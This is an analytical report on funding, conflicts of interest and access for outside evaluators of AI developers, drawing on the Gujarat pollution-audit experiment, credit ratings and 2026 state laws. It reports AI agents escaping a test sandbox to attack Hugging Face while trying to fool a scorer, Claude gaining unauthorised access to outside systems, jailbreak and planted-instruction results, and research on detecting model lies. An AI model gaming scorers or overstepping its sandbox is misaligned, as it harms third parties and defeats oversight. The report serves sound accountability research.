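Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but sells private ones to AI developers, which gives it a reason to favour them. Its early results don't show obvious favouritism. It is working with Nvidia on new benchmarks, yet it published a very poor score for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL on resisting instructions that attackers hide in the material a model reads. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private to stop developers from training on them. But this also means outsiders can't check the questions for mistakes, which, after the FrontierMath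 audit, is a reason for some caution about the exact percentages.

The tracker is too new to show whether its scores predict trouble, but the behaviour it measures has really happened at least once. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer. OpenAI's newer models now have the lowest cheating scores. The models may have improved, or the tracker's 25 scenarios may be unlike the conditions that led to the attack.

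### Washington's tests of Chinese models

CAISI, the US government's evaluator, tested three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025. When testers used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions that an attacker had planted.

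CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American industry, and the White House had told it to examine Chinese models. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the results showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Eric Hartford, who develops open models, called the report an attempt to demonise DeepSeek. He said it had found weak safeguards but no spyware or hidden back door.

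The comparison was also a little uneven. CAISI downloaded DeepSeek's models and ran them on its own computers, whereas some of the American models were commercial services, whose owners can add filters. A business that offers DeepSeek's model to customers could add filters too. However, a criminal could download the model without filters, just as CAISI did, so this was a fair test of that danger.

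Earlier evidence supports CAISI's finding about DeepSeek but not Lutnick's conclusion about foreign AI. In January 2025, researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 harmful prompts on DeepSeek's R1, which failed to block any of them. Llama 3.1, from the American company Meta, failed to block 96%, OpenAI's GPT-4o 86%, and OpenAI's o1-preview 26%. Some American models were therefore nearly as easy to misuse as the Chinese one. In Gray Swan's tests of cheating, models from American companies have the two worst scores.

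### Checks against real use

Almost no AI safety number has been checked against real-world outcomes. Crash-test ratings earned trust because researchers could compare them with road deaths. Nobody has done the equivalent for the AI Safety Index, Gray Swan's cheating rates or CAISI's jailbreak tests. According to *The perilous state of frontier AI*, Stanford's 2026 AI Index also found that leading developers regularly report capability results but report nothing for most safety benchmarks.

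OpenAI has come closest to a proper check. In June 2026 it described a way to simulate a new model's use before release and predict how often the model would misbehave. The post *The perilous state of frontier AI* says that the typical prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If OpenAI predicted 10 bad replies per 100,000 messages, an error of that size would mean the true figure was 15, or about 7. That is accurate enough to be useful, but the method could not measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. Behaviour just below that limit could still occur nearly 5,000 times in a billion messages. OpenAI also made the predictions and held the records of the conversations needed to test them, so this was not an outside check.

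Outside scrutiny has improved at least one count of real incidents. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and reported three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the search had missed some records, which the company noticed only while gathering material to share with METR. Those records contained a fourth case. All four cases happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the open internet.

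Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. Those records came largely from tests and training, so they can't show how often Claude does the same thing while working for customers.

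## Does it matter who pays the checker?

From 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat required factories with high pollution potential to hire an outside auditor every year to measure their emissions and report the readings to the regulator. Under this arrangement, which economists call issuer-pays, the party under scrutiny chooses and pays its own checker, as companies that issue bonds pay for their own credit ratings. The best evidence on how this affects safety numbers comes from Gujarat, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the auditors' terms at some plants but not others (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

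### The Gujarat experiment

The old system had safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified each audit team every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate. But plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or $200 to $300. Plants that disclosed a price had paid about 24,000 rupees on average. The required sampling and laboratory analysis for a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, would have cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors therefore can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

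The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. For about half of them, chosen at random, Duflo and colleagues changed four things. They assigned each plant an auditor at random. They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees per audit. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched those of the colleges. The most accurate auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

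Near the end of that year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old system, where the auditors had no warning that this might happen.

| Final season of the second year | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors reported as within the legal limit | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit when the colleges measured | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

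False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. At least a third of passing readings were false under the old system, compared with a minimum of about one in twelve under the new one.

The false readings also tended to fall just under the limit. For soot and dust from boilers, 73% of reports under the old system were between 75% and 100% of the limit. The colleges found 19% of readings in that range and 59% over the limit. The auditors seem to have picked numbers that would pass without looking suspiciously good.

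Some firms worked under both systems at once (15 of 34 in the second year), and the same firm reported more violations at the plants where the new terms applied. This is hard to explain by saying that the old system attracted dishonest people. The higher fee alone is also an unlikely explanation, since a firm that was simply better off could have done better work everywhere.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. The dirtiest plants cut their emissions most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. Because the cuts were concentrated at those plants, the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The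 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping their readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment can't show how much of this came from changing who paid, because several reforms began together. Every plant in the reformed group had a randomly assigned auditor, who received a higher fee from a central fund and was subject to repeat measurements. The accuracy bonus followed a year later. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the reforms separately, and they doubt that some would work alone. For example, if plants could still choose their auditors, a firm with a reputation for leniency would win more work even if a central fund paid it. If nobody repeated the measurements, a plant could bribe its assigned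 auditor.

Two comparisons suggest that the repeat measurements and the bonus did a good deal to make audits more accurate. Reported pollution in the reformed group had been drifting down, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus began. Under the old system, auditors were more accurate when the colleges had recently checked one of their plants, even though the plants still chose and paid them. Neither comparison was randomized, so both are weaker evidence than the main result.

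The central pool also consisted of money raised for the study. The experiment shows that auditors can report honestly when outsiders pay them, but it did not test the industry levy that most reformers of AI auditing have in mind.

It is also harder to test AI evaluators by repeating their measurements. The method works for auditors measuring pollution from a chimney because two competent teams should get about the same answer. But OpenAI and Epoch AI got very different scores for o3 on FrontierMath, and neither had invented its result. Until evaluators agree on methods, a bonus for matching a second evaluator's result might reward them for thinking alike.

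### Shopping for a pass

Credit ratings are the best-known failure of the issuer-pays model. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate bundles of mortgages. Kalkar and colleagues describe how a bank that didn't get a top rating from one agency would go to another. Many of the top-rated bundles collapsed with the housing market. The collapse doesn't prove that fees corrupted the ratings, because many investors risking their own money misjudged housing just as badly.

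Comparisons between raters are more convincing. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of a single agency. The internal team monitoring ratings judged complex debts more accurately than the team closer to the business, and the difference predicted later downgrades. Another study they cite compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed most where the issuer-paid agency had the most business at stake.

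Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, while Standard & Poor's went on charging investors until 1974, which created something close to a natural experiment. The accounting researchers John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie reported in 2012 that Moody's gave the same bonds higher ratings than Standard & Poor's did while only Moody's charged issuers. Once Standard & Poor's charged issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

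Car owners also shop around. In 2013 the business researcher Victor Bennett and three colleagues published a study of 28 million vehicle-emissions tests at more than 11,000 stations in New York State. The state restricts what stations can charge, so they have to compete for customers in other ways, and many drivers want a pass. Stations with more competitors nearby passed a larger share of cars. They were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed. Places with many stations may differ in other ways that affect the pass rate, but it's hard to see why failed customers would leave more often there unless they were looking for an easier test.

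In all these cases the customer could leave, which may matter as much as the fee. In 2008 New York's attorney general tried a partial remedy by getting the credit rating agencies to agree to charge up front. An issuer that disliked its rating then still had to pay, but it could take its next bond to another agency. In drug research the sponsor has even more control, since it can pay for the trial, design it and decide whether anyone sees the result.

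### Who can stop paying?

It matters who pays the checker, but it also matters who picks the checker and who can cut off the funds after an unwelcome result.

| Model | Who pays | Who picks the checker | Who can stop the money | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer-pays | The company under scrutiny | The same company | The same company | Credit ratings |
| Insurers | Many insurers | The insurers | The insurers | Insurance Institute for Highway Safety |
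| Philanthropy | Donors | Donors, though developers decide whom to let in | Donors | METR |
| Government | Taxpayers | Government | Government | UK's AI Security Institute |
| User fees | Companies that want a licence | The law | Legislature | Food and Drug Administration |
| Mandatory pooled levy | Companies across the industry | An independent fund | Legislature | Proposal by Kalkar and colleagues |
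| Trust or endowment | A donor, in advance | Trustees | Nobody, until the money runs out | Meta's Oversight Board |

*Frontier AI Auditing* gives particular attention to payment by insurers or regulators, because an insurer that misjudges a risk loses money. It doesn't recommend any payment model, though, on the grounds that there is little evidence about how the alternatives perform. Insurers also have little reason to measure harms they don't cover, or disasters so large that they would bankrupt the insurer anyway, and they have been asking governments about excluding AI risks from their cover.

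Companies that fund a regulator through user fees can't choose who checks their products. Since 1992 American drug companies have paid fees towards the Food and Drug Administration's reviews, and a company that dislikes the agency's decision can't take its drug to a rival agency. But Congress must renew the fees every five years, after the agency negotiates with the industry, so the companies have some influence as a group that none of them has alone.

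Kalkar and colleagues want a mandatory levy on AI companies. A fund that neither the companies nor the evaluators control would collect the money and assign the work. Evaluators would bid by submitting a plan, and the fund would compare prices only among plans that were good enough. It would pay evaluators as they completed each stage, with nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more faults. A company could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but it couldn't choose the replacement.

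This would end shopping, but one of the proposal's main models is a weaker precedent than it looks. A compulsory levy on public companies funds the board that has overseen American company auditors since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, yet the companies still hire and pay their own auditors. The board is closer to Gujarat's engineering colleges, which checked the checkers' work, than to Gujarat's central pool. A levy on AI would also draw most of its money from a handful of very large developers, whereas more than 100 insurers share the cost of the crash-test institute.

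A trust protects a checker only while the money lasts. Meta put $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions about what users may post. The trust is irrevocable, so Meta can't take the money back if the board embarrasses it. But the sum was meant to cover about six years, and the board has since needed more from Meta. A true endowment would fund the checker from its investment returns. At a 4% annual payout, an institute that spends $20 million a year would need an endowment of $500 million, which the AI industry could provide much more easily than a charity could raise it.

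Mixed funding is another option. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, gets money from both the American government and vehicle makers.

### Where AI's checkers get their money

METR runs on donations from supporters that include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative based at TED), the UK's AI Security Institute, several foundations and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. It also has a small contract with the European AI Office. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, but it uses large amounts of free computing credit from them. It refuses donations from employees of leading AI developers. An undated METR fundraising post described a looser rule, which allowed donations from these employees, except senior decision-makers, if they made up less than half of its funding. The current rule is better, because the risk of losing even much less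 than half its budget could worry an evaluator.

The free credit is a smaller problem than a fee would be, since METR can't spend it on salaries. But a developer can withdraw it, and METR would then have to find the money or do less testing.

Epoch AI has more financial ties to developers and is unusually open about them. Its *Funders* page lists paid and joint work with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. The projects with OpenAI include the FrontierMath test and its 2026 audit. Epoch AI also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks. It argues that the gains would give it more to spend in a future where its work mattered most. That may be sensible planning, but it means Epoch AI profits if AI companies do well, and its figures help investors judge AI's progress.

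Epoch AI's dependence on one donor is more striking. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, has given it about $47.8 million since 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. That total is roughly 96% of the value of donations listed with an amount on the page. Coefficient Giving could probably close Epoch AI by not renewing its grants, while no developer could do so by cancelling a contract.

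A rule against taking money from AI companies doesn't exclude money from people who own shares in them. Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt all invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Tallinn has given to Epoch AI directly and is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has supported both Epoch AI and METR. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main donors behind Coefficient Giving, and Schmidt's foundation has funded both evaluators. The three may have sold or given away their shares since, and there is no sign that any of them has tried to influence a result.

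AVERI, a nonprofit that campaigns for outside audits of AI developers but doesn't carry them out, takes a different view of insiders' money. Its founder, Miles Brundage, used to work on policy at OpenAI. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) reports that AVERI had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, partly from current and former employees of AI developers. Brundage said these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. AVERI can accept such gifts more safely than METR could, because it doesn't judge particular models. Its more relevant conflict of interest comes from another donor, the AI Underwriting Company, which sells insurance against AI risks, writes standards that auditors could check, and stands to gain if audits become normal.

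Some critics take developers' money too. Duffy reports in *Child safety lab launching ‘independent crash testing’ for AI tools* that Common Sense Media started its Youth AI Safety Institute with a $20 million annual budget from backers including Anthropic, Pinterest and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Common Sense Media says its funders have no say in the research. Months later, the institute published its harsh assessment of ChatGPT, which is better evidence of independence than that promise because the finding was unwelcome to one of the institute's main funders. It's less clear that the finding was unwelcome to Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI, so an equally harsh report on an Anthropic product would be useful further evidence.

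LMArena, which ranks chatbots, began as a university project and is now a business. Visitors to its site vote for the better of two anonymous answers, so the ranking measures popularity, not safety. In 2025 it raised $100 million from investors led by Andreessen Horowitz, which had also backed the AI developers xAI and Mistral, and it began selling evaluations to developers. That April, "The Leaderboard Illusion", a paper led by a team at Cohere, had reported that some large developers could test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. Meta had tried 27 before it released Llama 4. Even if all 27 had been equally good, the luckiest would have looked better than it was. LMArena replied that any developer was free to submit more models. The objection is sound, although Cohere also had a stake because it sells models that appear in the ranking.

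SaferAI grades the safety plans that developers publish, so it doesn't need special access from them. A developer can't punish a low grade by withdrawing access, but it can make grading harder by publishing less.

### Donors' beliefs and a shortage of experts

Much of the philanthropic money in this field comes from people who think AI could cause a catastrophe, so an evaluator that kept finding small risks might worry about losing its next grant. METR's finding that AI slowed programmers down shows that evaluators do publish results that weaken the case for fearing a catastrophe. But we can't tell from a few examples how many similar projects nobody proposed.

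Evaluators' social ties to developers' staff may influence them more than grants do. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning from the Center for Democracy & Technology that these ties could produce an intellectual monoculture. People who share a social circle may overlook the same problem even when no one pressures them. They may also find it awkward to accuse a former colleague of carelessness.

Requiring evaluators to have no ties to developers might leave hardly anyone to do the work. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated in January 2026 that the specialist organisations had only a few hundred full-time staff between them. METR had between 21 and 50, and Apollo Research 15 to 20. Kahn notes that developers often lure away the few people with both technical and governance skills. METR says in its fundraising post that it has to compete with developers on pay. A strict ban on insiders could therefore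 leave independent evaluators who couldn't tell when a developer was misleading them.

Narrower rules would exclude fewer people. Kalkar and colleagues would bar anyone from evaluating a company in which they or their immediate family hold shares, and would stop evaluators from selling advice to the companies they assess. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a waiting period for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. Brundage suggests teams that combine people from accounting firms, cybersecurity, universities and AI safety groups. This would help with the monoculture as long as the newcomers had a real say in the conclusions.

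None of these rules deals with sincere belief, and Kalkar and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to measure it. But they borrow an idea from forensic science that could help, which is to slip unmarked test cases into an evaluator's ordinary work. A tester could hand over a model with a deliberate fault, or a harmless one with a bad reputation, and see what the evaluator reported. Because the tester would know the right answer, this would also get around the lack of agreed methods that makes a Gujarat-style bonus difficult. The test cases would catch errors in both directions, whether they came from money, friendship or conviction.

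Gujarat also gives some reason for optimism, because the same auditors reported far more honestly when the terms of their work changed.

### What Illinois, California and Connecticut require

Three American states passed laws on AI auditors in 2026. Only Illinois's law requires developers to have an audit, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls it the first such requirement in any state. California and Connecticut are building a market of approved checkers that companies can choose to use.

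California's governor signed two bills in September. One, SB 813, has a state agency designate "independent verification organizations" that have shown their expertise and independence. The agency has until January 2028 to set up the system, according to a summary from the California Legislature. A late draft of the bill listed "conflicts of interest that impair independence" among the problems the agency must consider in its procedures. The other, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. CIO Dive reports that it comes with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. How strict these rules are will depend largely on the agency.

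Connecticut's law, HB 5222, sets up a pilot in which the state approves up to five expert-led verifiers to assess AI systems against standards it sets. A company that passes can use the result as supporting evidence if someone sues it. This gives companies a reason to volunteer, but it also makes a favourable result worth money to them. The limit of five might not stop companies from shopping for a lenient verifier, since issuers shopped for credit ratings before 2008 even though three agencies dominated the market.

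Illinois has the most detailed rules. From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers that make the most powerful models and have annual revenue above $500 million to hire an auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's safety requirements, which include following its own published safety plan. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. The auditor must show that it is competent, name the people who did the work and report any conflicts of interest they had.

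The act bans financial interests but doesn't define the term, so it's unclear whether the ban would exclude an auditor that has a small holding of a developer's shares in a diversified portfolio, or one that receives free computing credit. The act also doesn't mention other paid work for the same developer, or jobs that the auditor's staff recently held there.

But the developer still chooses the auditor, pays it and can hire a different one the next year. An auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient even if this year's fee is fixed. In some ways these rules are looser than the ones that failed in Gujarat, where the regulator certified every auditor and no firm could keep a client for more than three years. American auditors might behave better, since developers face more publicity than a textile mill in Surat and the state's attorney general can seek penalties against them.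 Illinois could also let developers keep paying but, as in the Gujarat experiment, have a second team repeat a random sample of each auditor's work.

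## Does it matter what the checker may see and publish?

AI developers are harder to check than Gujarat's auditors were, because most of the evidence is on the developer's own computers. In Gujarat, engineering colleges could check an auditor by measuring the same chimney again. Even an honest evaluator with secure funding may be unable to test an AI developer's claim or to publish what it finds. The reviewers of Tamiflu, for example, could not test claims about the drug until they got the company's trial reports.

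### Five levels of access

| What the evaluator gets | Claims it can test | Claims it can't test |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | Whether the chatbot ever gives a certain kind of harmful reply | How often real users get such replies |
| A programming interface (API) | How often a model fails on thousands of chosen prompts | What the model could do without its safeguards |
| A version without safeguards | Whether the model has a dangerous ability | Whether the safeguards on the released version work |
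| The model's internal calculations | Whether there are signs that the model is lying or has recognised a test | How people inside and outside the company use the model |
| Company records and staff | How often incidents happen, and whether public claims match private data | Anything the company didn't record or won't show |

Deeper access doesn't always replace shallower access. If a model doesn't explain how to grow a dangerous virus when asked, it may lack the knowledge, or its safeguards may be blocking the answer. An evaluator needs a version without safeguards to tell the difference. But testing that version doesn't show how easily a criminal could get around the safeguards, so the evaluator also has to attack the ordinary product. The API isn't a perfect substitute for the product either, because a company may add filters or age checks to its app that the API lacks.

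Developers who let anyone download their models give up control over most of these levels. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the evaluator's past tests and marks those of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen as done without company involvement. METR tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in partnership with the companies.

METR found a discrepancy in 2026 that only company records could have revealed. In its public risk report that August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just under 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. "About 2" would have been more informative than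 the public statement, though the statement wasn't false. METR found the discrepancy without trying Anthropic's unreleased models, which it had not asked to do.

### Can more data make up for less access?

Companies resist opening up their models, so it would help to know when evaluators can do without internal access. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated audits whose correct answers they already knew. For each audit, they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to act as the auditor. They varied how much of the target model the probe could access, how many queries it got, and the probe's size, which stood in for the auditor's computing power.

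They then measured the probe's accuracy at every combination and drew lines through the combinations with equal accuracy, like contour lines on a map. If one line passes through both "much access, few queries" and "little access, many queries", an auditor can substitute one resource for the other.

One audit tested how well the probe detected lies by four language models with downloadable weights. The score is the chance that the probe rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A hidden layer is one stage of a model's calculations between reading a question and answering it.

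| Average score for detecting lies | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

On average, thirty times as many transcripts raised the score from about 0.73 to 0.90, while access to one hidden layer raised it to 0.92 with no extra transcripts. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. For an audit like this, a company could therefore give the auditor access to only one layer with little loss in the score. Mistral's model was an exception, because more data could make up for the missing layers. A rule based on one model might therefore require too much access to another, or too little.

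These scores are for the kinds of lies the probe was trained on. With full access and the most data, the average score was 0.99 on familiar lies and 0.67 on new kinds. On one new kind, the probes for two of the models did no better than guessing. Extra training data often slightly lowered the scores on new kinds, perhaps because the probe was learning quirks of its training examples. Full access didn't solve the problem of detecting deception that nobody has catalogued, which is the kind evaluators worry about most.

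Access mattered much less when the task was to measure whether a model treats two groups of people differently. The measure is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so anyone who can query the model enough times can estimate it. With a reasonably large probe, more queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10, while more access generally reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

The remaining audit involved a dishonest developer who answers a query with the model's response to a different input. A probe that had access only to the model's final yes or no scored 0.50, however many queries it made. It began to detect the substitution only with access to the model's raw scores and hidden layers. An auditor who relies on an API therefore needs some other reason to believe that the answers come from the right model.

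Goyal and colleagues used tiny classifiers instead of language models for two of the three audits. Their contour charts also show the best of 64 runs at each setting, which makes the results look better than a typical run. They did not test company records, and no amount of querying would have revealed the private estimate that METR found.

### The effect of an unused veto

METR described the terms of its May 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report in an appendix. METR had a nondisclosure agreement with the company, so Anthropic checked the review before publication and could redact sensitive information. METR could have disclosed that redactions had been made, but Anthropic made none. Anthropic could also veto the whole review, which METR said was because the process was still a pilot. METR wants to limit the company's control to redactions in future.

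Suppose a company claims that a risk is low, and an evaluator agrees with such claims 90% of the time when they are true and 30% of the time when they are false. Agreement is three times as likely if the claim is true, so a reader who starts at even odds should be 75% confident in the claim after seeing the evaluator agree. If the company blocks publication of every disagreement, each published agreement is still equally strong evidence, but readers never see the warnings.

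Now suppose the company never vetoes anything, but the evaluator fears a veto and reports half of its disagreements as agreement with reservations. The evaluator will now agree 95 times in 100 when the claim is true and 65 times in 100 when it is false. The ratio falls from 3 to about 1.5, and the reader's confidence in the claim should rise only to 59%. Even an unused veto can therefore make the evaluator's agreement much less informative.

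In its review, METR called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, so the review doesn't look softened. Anthropic also let METR say publicly throughout the process that a review was under way, so the company could not have suppressed it without people noticing.

Anthropic saw drafts of METR's review before publication and planned to correct its own report in response. METR therefore wrote two versions. One covered the report as METR had received it, and the other dropped two criticisms that METR expected the corrections to resolve. METR published both and recommended the first. Showing a draft to the company is fair and can catch mistakes, and publishing both versions lets readers see what the company's response changed.

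By November, METR could also reveal whether its findings depended on redacted material. It did so in its heavily redacted assessment of how fast the company's research was accelerating, which included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Brinsa reports that METR acknowledged readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, was less opaque. METR said that nothing redacted from it had been important to its conclusions, except where noted.

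Evaluators also restrict themselves. As of February 2026, METR told its staff not to comment on developers based on non-public information, and to avoid blanket statements about them except in official communications. It also warned staff against confirming that they did not have access to something, since outsiders could work out the rest by elimination. These rules are sensible for people who hold confidential information, but they mean that when METR's staff say nothing about a company, it isn't a sign that they found nothing wrong.

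### The AEF-1 standard

Adan and colleagues summarise the minimum conditions that AEF-1, a 2025 standard, sets for outside evaluations. The evaluator must at least be able to ask the model open-ended questions, and ideally see its internals. The evaluator also needs enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, and enough time to be thorough. It must control the scope, the methods and how the results are presented, and be open about its methods.

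METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents seems to have fallen short on several of these. According to Goyal and colleagues, it was the only outside investigation, and three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices. They had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance, they could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information. AEF-1 is a standard for testing models, and reconstructing a past incident may depend more on logs than on new queries. But a fixed list of questions seriously handicaps any investigation, because the people who agree on it don't yet know what the investigators will find.

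AEF-1 applies to evaluators who already have access. Adan and colleagues point out that it doesn't address who gets access, or whether a provider can later withdraw what an evaluator depends on. Their example is Kenya's AI Safety Institute, which designed tasks for an international test of AI agents in 2025. They found no record that the institute ran any of the models itself.

### Evaluators inside the company

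In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Amodei said the evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models (quoted in SE Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later.

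Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) quotes two unnamed people who said that OpenAI and Anthropic had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to rivals. Ideas under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Anonymous sources deserve some caution, but the companies' own responses partly support the story. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), a summary of the Reuters report, says that Anthropic admitted approving new evaluators' reports, while OpenAI defended cuts that protected confidential information.

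Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR this kind of access. Six METR employees now have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it can still require them to redact some sensitive findings. These terms are a real improvement on those of May, but the November assessment shows how much a company can withhold through redactions alone.

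Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture for what Kalkar and colleagues describe as a full-service evaluation practice. They cite it as an example of a developer commissioning and paying for its own evaluation. METR, by contrast, takes no payment for its assessments. Accenture also has a commercial partnership with Anthropic to bring Claude to business customers, so a damaging report could put more than its evaluation fee at risk.

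SE Gyges objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. The comparison with banks is weak here, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisors after a bad report. During METR's autumn assessment, Anthropic could decline individual requests, though the access it gave exceeded METR's expectations. Developers can also refuse an evaluator altogether. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute.

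Deep access is still worth having on these terms. METR could not have estimated Anthropic's acceleration from outside, and an estimate with most of its evidence missing is better than none. But the proposed ban on working at two developers at once could make evaluators more dependent on their hosts. It would stop an evaluator from comparing companies directly, and a team with only one host has more to lose by offending it. A waiting period before evaluators could join a rival's staff would address the fear of leaks with fewer drawbacks.

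If a claim can be tested through an API alone, outsiders who need nothing else from the company are the better choice. There can be many more of them, and they can check each other's work.

### Reasons for secrecy

Developers have good reasons for some of these limits. Goyal and colleagues note that even API access can help people copy a model's abilities, extract its training data or find ways around its safeguards. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive.

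Security is a strong reason to withhold the exact prompts that defeat a safeguard, at least until the company has fixed the safeguard. The failure rate gives an attacker little practical help, so the security case for withholding it is weak.

Privacy matters most for records of real conversations. To check how ChatGPT replies to suicidal users, an evaluator would have to study some of the most private messages people write. OpenAI could let the evaluator choose a random sample, run the evaluator's own grading software on OpenAI's computers, and take away only the totals. The evaluator would still need to read a few conversations, with names removed, to check that the software was grading them properly.

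Trade secrets are the hardest case. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the November redactions by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That is a serious concern for anyone who fears a race between AI companies, but the same details would help outsiders judge how fast Anthropic is going. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a risk. The public can't tell whether a given redaction protects a trade secret or hides something embarrassing. One remedy would be for a referee the company didn't choose to read the redacted passages and say publicly whether each cut was justified.

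### Getting evidence without permission

Researchers can already test public products without asking, but Adan and colleagues note that those who do may lose their access or face legal threats. Elon Musk's company X, for example, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate over its research. These risks have led to calls for a "safe harbour", a rule that would stop companies from suing researchers or closing their accounts for testing products in good faith and reporting problems responsibly. But a safe harbour would protect only the shallower levels of access. It would not oblige a company to hand over its records or a version without safeguards.

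The European Union goes further for online platforms. Its Digital Services Act lets researchers apply to a national regulator for non-public data from platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The application system began operating in October 2025. Applicants must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, study a risk to society that the law covers and make their results available for free. A platform can object that a request would endanger security or trade secrets, but the regulator decides. If Meta refused an academic data now, as it did during its 2020 election study, the academic could appeal to the regulator.

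In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. But the act was written for social networks, online shops and search engines. If the Commission designates a very large AI service under the act, it could help researchers study how that service affects its users, but it doesn't give them a right to test an unreleased model.

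A subpoena can get more information from a company than either of these can. In 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, reportedly seeking documents about safety incidents and safeguards. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The agency can take a company that refuses to court, which gives it far more leverage than an evaluator who may lose access to the company.

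| Route | What it can reach | Who can refuse | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluator | Internal records, staff and sometimes models | The developer | The evaluator's report, after redactions |
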